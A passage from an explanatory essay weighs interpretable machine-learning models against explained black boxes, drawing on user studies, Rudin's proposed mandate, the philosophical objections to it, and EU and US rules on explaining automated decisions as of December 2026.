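People also vary in how well they use different readable forms. *Rules or Weights?* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) asked 340 online participants to predict the output of a small neural network from six features of a wine or a mushroom. Another 300 people had failed a simple comprehension check. Participants learned about the network from a surrogate, which was a small decision tree, a set of linear weights or a mixture of the two. The researchers chose cases on which each surrogate agreed with the network 90% of the time.

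Whether a tree or weights helped people more depended on the data and on whether the explanation stayed on the screen. For mushrooms, participants who could see the tree predicted the network's output correctly in 78.7% of trials, compared with 65.6% for those who could see the weights. For wines, participants who had to answer from memory did better after studying weights (72.3%) than after studying a tree (63.9%). Participants found it harder to change one feature so that the network's output switched than to predict the output. For wines, they managed this in 43.6% of trials with weights and 26.8% with rules.

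Someone who applied a surrogate perfectly would have predicted the network's output correctly 90% of the time. Even the most accurate participants, who had the mushroom tree in view, scored 11 points lower. Misapplying the surrogate reduced their accuracy about as much as its imperfect fidelity would have on its own.

A readable form also helps little if people do not understand the features. In *Improving Explanations*, Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026) give the example of a loan refused because the applicant's "character" was too low. They asked people to rate how well they understood each feature in two datasets, then trained models on the five best-understood of the ten most useful features. Accuracy remained high, but they have not yet tested the explanations on users.

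### Concepts that people can correct

Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, tested 705 laypeople in two studies. One group classified emails as legitimate or fraudulent, and the other sorted photographs of sparrows into two species. Each person judged ten items, eight of which the model classified correctly. The model used six yes-or-no concepts, such as "time pressure" in an email or a "striped chest" on a bird.

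| Help from the model | Emails judged correctly | Sparrows judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Predicted label only | 81% | 79% |
| Label and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Label and concepts that users can change | 83% | 83% |

Most of the improvement came from having a prediction at all. Adding concepts raised average accuracy by two to four points over the label alone, and none of these differences was statistically significant. But on emails that the model got wrong, people who saw fixed concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for people who saw only the label. In the apartment experiments, showing people more had the opposite effect. This may be because a reader can check a concept such as "time pressure" against the email, but can't check a weight of $350,000 against the apartment.

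With sparrows, participants who could change the concepts changed 33% of the wrongly detected ones and 5% of the correct ones. About a third of these participants never changed any. The others judged 86% of the birds correctly, significantly more than the label-only group. But excluding those who never changed a concept may have removed less motivated people from this group and not from the label-only group. Bogani and colleagues reply that the same exclusion made no difference with emails, which makes motivation a less likely explanation but does not rule it out.

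In both studies, people who used the controls agreed less with the claim that the system could outperform a novice than the label-only group did. That is reasonable after seeing a model detect concepts wrongly, and they still made accurate decisions.

### More trust, even in wrong predictions

Explaining a black box helped people most in an experiment with experts. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* describes this experiment, in which Senoner and colleagues had radiologists look for lung lesions on chest x-rays. The radiologists were 4.7 percentage points more accurate with saliency maps than with a black box alone. The article attributes the gain to their improved ability to tell correct outputs from incorrect ones. A map that highlights a suspicious area can help a radiologist who knows what a lesion looks like, even if it does not faithfully describe the network's computation.

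Explanations can also make people worse at judging predictions. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), participants followed an AI's predictions more often when they came with an explanation written by a language model. Much of the increase came from following wrong predictions, and decisions were no more accurate overall. People who saw only the prediction were better at telling when to follow it.

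Ratings of trust cannot reveal this problem. Clinicians in *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* reported more trust and understanding with each type of post-hoc explanation tested (feature attributions, counterfactuals and rules). In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), eight people who marked brief arousals in sleep recordings rated the usefulness of transparent support 9.0 out of 10 and that of black-box support 7.4. Neither set of ratings shows whether users trusted the model more only when it was right. In the first apartment experiment, people said they were more confident in the readable two-feature model than in the eight-feature black box, yet they followed both equally closely.

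How much an explanation can help also depends on what people can do without it. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed two earlier experiments and found that explanations reliably helped people detect deceptive texts, but that their value differed substantially between tasks. It recommends testing people without explanations first, then choosing explanations that supply what they lack.

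### Small tasks and lay participants

Few experiments involve the people who would use the models at work. The review *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) lists 16 studies that recruited crowd-workers and one that recruited actual users. A crowd-worker who earns a flat $2.50 for pricing apartments has less reason to study a model than a doctor who is responsible for a diagnosis. A professional valuer might also notice a third bathroom without a warning, so visible weights could harm experts less.

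The models in these experiments were small too, with two to eight features in the apartment study and six in the studies of surrogates and concepts. People might struggle more with larger models. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) cites an experiment with 100 participants that found longer explanations slowed people down and left them less satisfied. It also cites a survey that found user studies were often inconsistent about trust, understanding and performance. A hospital would need to compare how experts make their usual decisions with a readable model and with an explained black box, but none of the experiments described here did this.

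### Does the public prefer accuracy or interpretability?

People affected by a model may want to understand it even if this does not improve anyone's decisions. *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 2,475 non-experts in seven studies. In samples representative of the United States and the United Kingdom, people rated the importance of understandable AI at about 3.7 out of 5 across about twenty uses. They cared more when the stakes were high or the AI allocated something scarce, such as vaccines. Even for a model with 90% accuracy, they rated explainability as more than moderately important.

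In two of the studies, participants then moved a slider between an AI that was completely accurate but not at all explainable and one that was completely explainable but not at all accurate. On average they leaned modestly towards accuracy, by about a quarter of a standard deviation from the midpoint, and slightly more when stakes were high. The instructions described accuracy as making fewer mistakes, which Nussberger and colleagues admit may have made it more attractive. A completely inaccurate AI is also useless, however well people understand it. On tabular data, the real choice is often between models one or two points apart in accuracy, and the slider did not measure preferences over gaps that small.

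*Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* reports on two citizens' juries in the UK, each with 18 members who met for five days. Jurors voted on three AI systems that differed in accuracy and explainability, in two healthcare settings and two others. They favoured accuracy in healthcare, where they stressed the effect of decisions on patients and society. In the other two settings, they valued explainability at least as much as accuracy, partly because an explanation gives people a chance to learn and improve their future prospects.

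## Should interpretable models replace black boxes in high-stakes decisions?

Rudin's main policy proposal covers cases without the trade-off between accuracy and explanations that the citizens' juries faced. Rudin suggests a legal mandate against deploying a black box for certain high-stakes decisions "when there exists an interpretable model with the same level of performance". A second, weaker proposal would require organisations that introduce black boxes to "report the accuracy of interpretable modeling methods".

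Under the first proposal, selling a black box when an equally accurate interpretable model exists could count as false advertising, and the seller would have to make sure that no such model exists. Rudin expects this to rule out commercial scores that predict reoffending, and possibly commercial credit scores. She accepts that a mandate applied too broadly could drive companies out of areas where machine learning might benefit society. Under the second proposal, a company could still sell its black box, but buyers would see how much accuracy it adds over an interpretable model.

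Neither proposal would ban a black box that is more accurate than every interpretable alternative. Rudin goes further in her general advice to developers, which is to use interpretable models instead of explaining black boxes. She bases this advice partly on her experience in healthcare, criminal justice, energy and finance, where she has not yet found a high-stakes application that needs a complete black box. Many objections to her position apply to this advice but not to the proposals.

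### The argument for a mandate

The case for the first proposal has five premises:

1. For many high-stakes decisions, some interpretable model predicts as well as any black box.
2. Explaining a black box afterwards is not an adequate substitute for a readable model.
3. People who use a model, or whom it affects, make fewer or less harmful mistakes if they can read it.
4. Building the readable model costs less than the harm it prevents.
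5. Companies will not switch voluntarily, because black boxes earn them more.

Critics of the claim about accuracy can point to the pretrained networks that now lead the tabular benchmarks. In her interview with Scallan, Rudin replied that data on loans, criminal risk and many healthcare problems are too noisy to support such complex models. The mandate also doesn't depend on the claim being true everywhere, because it permits a black box where one predicts better.

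The claim that explanations are inadequate rests on Rudin's dilemma about fidelity and on the incompleteness of many explanations. Rudin shows saliency maps of one photograph that highlight much the same pixels for "Siberian husky" as for "transverse flute", so the maps cannot explain why the network chose one label over the other. Defenders can answer that a counterfactual, the smallest change that would alter the decision, is exactly true of the black box. Rudin objects that the smallest change differs from person to person. Paying off $1,000 of debt may be easy for one borrower and impossible for another who is about to get a pay rise, and the lender's database doesn't show these differences. A borrower who has the whole model can work out the easiest change for herself.

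### Facts outside the data, and errors in it

Judges and doctors often know things that the model leaves out. In the sleep apnoea example, the 62-year-old woman scores too low for a test if her blood pressure is normal. If her doctor knows that it is normal only because of medication, he can add the 4 points for high blood pressure, which raises her score to 2, enough for a test.

He could do the same with a black box by changing the entry for blood pressure and running the model again. Readability helps more when the extra fact doesn't correspond to any of the model's inputs. A judge who cannot see the COMPAS formula may not know that it leaves out the seriousness of the current crime. She could see the omission in a readable model, but she would not learn from it how much a brutal assault should raise the estimated risk. A published list of inputs would give her some of the same protection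 without revealing the formula.

Rudin's argument about typing errors also only partly supports interpretable models. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, most COMPAS surveys contain a mistake, but only about 3% of surveys with three inputs do. She reports that such mistakes sometimes decide bail, and that some people consider this a procedural injustice because two identical defendants can get different decisions at random. But the number of mistakes depends on how many inputs a model has, not on whether people can read it, so a readable GAM with 130 curves would suffer from as many typing errors as COMPAS. A mistake in one of three inputs is also more likely to change the prediction. Readability does let defendants see which entries mattered and check those first.

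Readability can also expose faults in the data. Rudin cites Zech and colleagues, who found that their network for reading x-rays was picking up on the word "portable", which appeared in some images and indicated the type of machine. Such a network may lose much of its accuracy at a hospital with different equipment. Rudin says an interpretable model would have exposed the problem, but grants that an explained black box would have too. Her own first attempt to predict failures in New York's electrical grid used a black box, and she told Scallan that it recommended repairs that made no sense. Engineers could help her find the faults only after she switched to simple models.

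These examples make a good case for using readable models while a team is building and checking a system. The evidence that they improve decisions in daily use is weaker, because people in the user studies often did not benefit from seeing how a model worked.

### Secrecy, gaming and labour

Rudin thinks only policy can overcome the profit motive behind black boxes. A company can charge for every COMPAS prediction, but no court would pay a licence fee for three rules that a clerk can apply from memory. The journalist Nicolas Kayser-Bril, quoted by Guillaud (2026) in *Interprétable plutôt qu’explicable*, also thinks the obstacle to interpretable models is commercial, and that lawmakers could easily require them where they perform as well as black boxes.

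Companies that sell secret scores can also profit without being held responsible for errors. A prisoner may spend extra years in prison because of a data-entry mistake, while the company that designed the score loses nothing. Rudin compares this with the agencies that rated mortgages before the 2008 financial crisis. She also cites BreezoMeter, whose secret model Google used during the 2018 California wildfires. The model rated the air as ideal for outdoor activities when other models rated it as dangerous and people found their cars covered in ash. Outsiders cannot find out why the model was wrong, but they discovered the error without seeing inside it, by comparing it with other models.

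Companies can reply that without secrecy nobody would pay to develop such models. Rudin suggests paying developers a lump sum and releasing the model to the public, and expects academics and charities to take an interest. This is plausible for a three-rule list, which is cheap to produce once the data exist. It is less plausible for a product that needs expensive data, regular updates and years of clinical testing, since the lump sum would have to be large.

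Another defence of secrecy is that people will game a model they can read. Rudin answers that a model people can game was probably badly designed. If a credit score rewards paying bills on time, applicants who try to raise it become better borrowers. But many useful features correlate with the outcome without causing it. Suppose people with a landline default less often. Once the bank publishes this, applicants can install one without becoming any more reliable, and the model loses accuracy. The bank can drop the feature, but then it loses the accuracy the feature added. Rudin's answer works for the parole list, because nobody can change their age or erase their past offences, but it works badly for detecting fraud, where criminals adapt to any rule they learn about.

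The remaining cost is expert labour. Rudin argues that this cost is small compared with the harm from a flawed model, but that depends on how many decisions the model is used for. If an interpretable model costs an extra $200,000 to build, a national lender that makes a million decisions spends an extra 20 cents on each, while a clinic that makes a thousand spends an extra $200. Buying software does not always help. Rudin notes that one company's commercial decision trees were reportedly often no better than those from the 1984 CART algorithm. A clinic with no analysts would therefore depend on others to build and publish the model.

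### The case for opaque but reliable models

Some philosophers who disagree with Rudin argue that people can use a model responsibly without understanding it. Alex John London (2019) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* that medicine has always relied on treatments that nobody fully understands. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they still prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder although its mechanism remains uncertain. They are justified because trials show that the drugs work. London concludes that when knowledge of causes is incomplete, verifying that a method gives accurate results can matter more than explaining how it does so.

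London's article also describes a demanding standard of justification that requires an expert system to show that its advice follows from causal knowledge and the principles of the field. Most interpretable models do not meet this standard. Anyone can follow the parole list's rule, which predicts an arrest for every man aged 18 to 20, but the rule does not explain why young men are arrested more often or why this should count against one with no record.

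The comparison with drugs supports strict testing more than it supports black boxes. Aspirin is the same molecule in every hospital, whereas a network's inputs change with the scanner and the patients. Drug trials usually measure outcomes in patients who take the drug, but developers often test a model only on old records. Doctors don't know how lithium works because no one has found out. A hospital that buys a black box when an equally accurate interpretable model is available is choosing not to know how its model works, and London's argument doesn't justify that choice.

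In *Who Is Afraid of Black Box Algorithms?* (2021), Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma give a more general theory, which they call computational reliabilism. Doboszewski and Elder explain in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) that, under this theory, researchers are justified in believing a system's results if the process that produces them yields trustworthy results most of the time. They can establish this reliability from the system's performance, as they would for a microscope. Durán and Jongsma add that doctors must still deliberate about what to do, even when a result is reliable.

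Doboszewski and Elder develop this view for astronomy. A worldwide network of radio telescopes collects data on black holes faster than astronomers can analyse them, and the image released in 2024 used observations from 2018. Machine learning could speed up the analysis. Doboszewski and Elder argue that astronomers can trust opaque methods only where other methods provide independent checks on the results. Where such checks exist, they see little need to make the opaque methods interpretable.

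Hospitals can often meet this condition. If a network flags a lung lesion, a biopsy shows whether it was right. Parole boards can only partly meet it, because they never learn whether a prisoner they refused to release would have been arrested again. If a model wrongly rates some group as dangerous and the board keeps people from that group in prison, no later outcome will reveal the mistake. Reading the model might reveal it, so the case for interpretability is stronger when a decision prevents people from observing whether it was wrong.

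Maya Krishnan (2020), in *Against Interpretability*, objects to treating interpretability as a goal. She argues that the word has no precise meaning when people apply it to algorithms, and that they usually want interpretability as a means to other ends, such as justifying a decision or avoiding discrimination, which they can often reach more directly. For example, an auditor can look for discrimination by examining the training data and comparing outcomes between groups, without knowing how the model works.

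Krishnan's argument is right about discrimination. The CORELS lists have unequal error rates for Black and white defendants, and an auditor finds this by counting errors; reading the lists would not reveal it. The argument is less convincing for a prisoner who wants to challenge his own case, because he has to know which entries in his file counted, and group statistics don't show that. A counterfactual from a black box might, so a readable model is still one of several means, but it is the only one he can check without the board's help.

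### The patient who prefers accuracy

Many people would accept an opaque diagnosis if it were more likely to be right. Ramachandram, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Transparent AI*, compare a diagnostic tool that is wrong in 2% of cases and explains nothing with a doctor who is wrong in 15% and can explain everything. They say most people involved would hesitate to trust the tool. But a patient who understands these error rates, and who believes the tool will do as well at her hospital as it did in testing, has a strong reason to choose it. Members of the citizens' juries reasoned similarly about healthcare.

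The example counts against a rule of always preferring readable models, but not against Rudin's mandate, because the tool and the doctor don't perform equally well. It also leaves out the alternative most important to the debate, a readable model with an error rate of, say, 3%.

*The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* replies that accuracy helps patients only if doctors use the system. It argues that clinicians may prefer an interpretable system to a more accurate black box, and that this preference alone is a reason to build the interpretable system. Suppose a black box would prevent 10 misdiagnoses per 1,000 patients if doctors always used it, and an interpretable system would prevent 8. If doctors use the black box for half of their patients and the interpretable system for 90%, the black box would prevent 5 misdiagnoses per 1,000 patients and the interpretable system would prevent 7.2.

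With these numbers the less accurate system does more good, but the result depends on how strongly doctors resist black boxes, and their resistance may fade as they gain experience. A patient could also object that her doctor should overcome this resistance. A hospital would need to settle the question by measuring how often doctors use each system and how their patients fare.

### What would "equally well" mean?

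To enforce the mandate, a regulator would first have to decide how to measure performance. On Bell and colleagues' housing data, the best black box and the best interpretable model nearly tied on overall accuracy, but XGBoost was seven points ahead of the decision tree among the houses each model ranked highest. The regulator should therefore choose a measure that fits the decision before anyone sees the results, and should check accuracy for small groups as well as on average.

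A mandate to use interpretable models when they perform as well as black boxes must also define how large a lead exempts a black box. Suppose two models disagree on 10% of cases. If a hospital tests both on the same 500 patients, the measured difference in accuracy has a margin of error of about 2.8 percentage points, so a real gap of two points could easily go undetected. With 50,000 patients, the margin of error is under 0.3 points, and even a half-point gap would be detectable. Whether the mandate applies would therefore depend on the size of the test if "no statistically significant difference" counts as equal performance. Requiring exact equality instead would exempt almost any black box with a tiny lead.

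Drug regulators face the same difficulty when a company wants to show that a new drug is no worse than an old one. They set the largest acceptable loss in advance and check whether the data rule out a bigger one. If two models score equally in a test but disagree on 10% of cases, ruling out a loss of more than one percentage point takes about 3,800 patients. A hospital with only 500 cannot show that the readable model is good enough, and usually cannot show that the black box is better either. The choice then depends on which side has the burden of proof. Rudin would put it on the seller of the black box, so a hospital in doubt would use the readable model.

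How much accuracy to give up for a readable model also depends on the number of decisions and the harm each error does. High stakes are the usual reason for demanding a readable model, but they also make each lost point of accuracy more harmful.

Somebody must also search for an equally accurate interpretable model, and failing to find one does little to show that none exists. Even a certificate from GOSDT covers only trees built from the conditions that the developers supplied. A company that wants to sell a black box has an incentive to search badly, for instance by leaving the interpretable models untuned. Outsiders have more reason to search well, but they need the data. FICO's challenge worked because the company released its data, so Rudin's team could look for an interpretable model itself. Medical and criminal records are harder to release, so a regulator might instead require a minimum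 search, such as a tuned EBM, an optimised tree and a scoring system, all with the same features as the black box. The regulator would also need a rule for what happens when somebody finds an equally accurate interpretable model after a hospital has installed the black box.

A mandate for interpretable models needs a definition of "interpretable", a term Krishnan criticizes as vague. Rudin says no single definition is possible, since what helps a judge may not help a radiologist. Without a definition, a company could call a decision tree with 500 leaves interpretable. A regulator could define the term separately for each use, for example by requiring that a trained parole officer can work out the prediction by hand in five minutes.

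Rudin's weaker proposal avoids most of these difficulties. The company publishes the accuracy of both its black box and an interpretable model, and the buyer decides whether the difference justifies using the black box, so nobody has to rule that the two are equally accurate. The company could still make its black box look good by comparing it with a poorly built interpretable model. Rudin expects fear of criticism to prevent this, but critics need access to the data or an independent test. With such a test, the reporting requirement would be much easier to enforce than the mandate, and the reported accuracies would show for which decisions a mandate makes sense.

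### What the law demanded in December 2026

In the European Union and the United States, an explanation can satisfy each of the main legal duties to explain automated decisions, though the conditions differ. None of these duties requires an interpretable model.

| Rule | Application | What it demands |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | In force | An explanation of how an automated decision used the person's data |
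| EU AI Act, Article 13 | From 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | High-risk systems transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | From 2 August 2026, with exceptions | An explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision |
| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B | In force | The specific main reasons for refusing credit |

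The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and significantly affect a person. When the law permits such a decision, the person can ask for human intervention, contest the decision and obtain "meaningful information about the logic involved". Rudin complained in her paper that it was unclear whether such an explanation had to be accurate, complete or faithful to the model.

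The leading case on this point is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor credit risk. Dun & Bradstreet told her little more than that it had given certain data about her equal weight. An Austrian court found that this information even suggested she was creditworthy. An expert appointed by the court thought the company should disclose the formula, her value for each factor and the intervals that receive the same value.

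The Court of Justice held that she has a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because she could not understand them. The complexity of the calculations does not excuse the company from explaining them. But the Austrian court could accept information about how much the result would have changed with different data, which is a counterfactual explanation. If the company claims a trade secret, it must show the protected information to the data protection authority or a court, which then balances the two sides' interests.

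The judgment favours neither strategy outright. A lender can keep its black box and give a counterfactual. A lender with an interpretable model could still fail to comply with the law if it only sent out a readable but lengthy formula. However, the words "actually applied" seem to rule out a surrogate that matches the scores by using features the model doesn't use, which partly answers Rudin's complaint.

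Article 13 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness, to design them so that the organisations using them can interpret the output and use it appropriately. A system with a suitable explanation tool could comply even if those organisations could not follow its computation. The EU postponed the article in 2026 through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. It now applies from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Providers also lack detailed guidance. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, only one of the technical standards for high-risk systems had appeared, and it concerns quality management.

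Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" from the organisation that made the decision. The right covers most uses in Annex III and applies when the decision is based on a system's output. Unlike the GDPR's rules on automated decisions, it can therefore cover cases where a human has the final say. The Digital Omnibus did not postpone this article, which has applied since the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026.

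In practice the right may have little effect yet. It concerns high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027, so an organisation could argue that it has nothing to explain before then. The amended Act also exempts high-risk systems already in use by that date, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change. A private bank that installs a black box before December 2027 and does not significantly change its design could therefore avoid these duties, although the GDPR would still apply to its fully automated decisions.

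US law gives refused borrowers a more specific right. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, lenders must state the principal reasons for a refusal. A lender must name the factors it scored, such as "age of automobile", even if the applicant cannot see how they relate to credit. It may not just tick the nearest reason on a standard form. But it does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so a correct list of factors is enough.

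The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau explained what this means for black boxes in its circular *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022). Lenders could not use complex algorithms if this prevented them from giving specific and accurate reasons, and not understanding their own model did not excuse them. In a note, the bureau added that lenders who rely on post-hoc explanations must be able to validate them, which "may not be possible with less interpretable models". This came close to banning black boxes whose explanations nobody can check, but lenders could still use a black box if they could validate its explanations.

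The bureau withdrew the circular on 12 May 2025, according to the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC) library entry *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022). The withdrawal removed the bureau's interpretation but did not change the underlying statute or regulation. Regulation B itself changed on 21 July 2026. The three major changes described in NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* concern indirect discrimination, the discouragement of applicants and special credit programmes, and leave the duty to give reasons in place.

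None of the rules in the table imposes even Rudin's weaker duty. A lender can comply with all of them without ever testing an interpretable model on its data, as long as it can explain its black box accurately.
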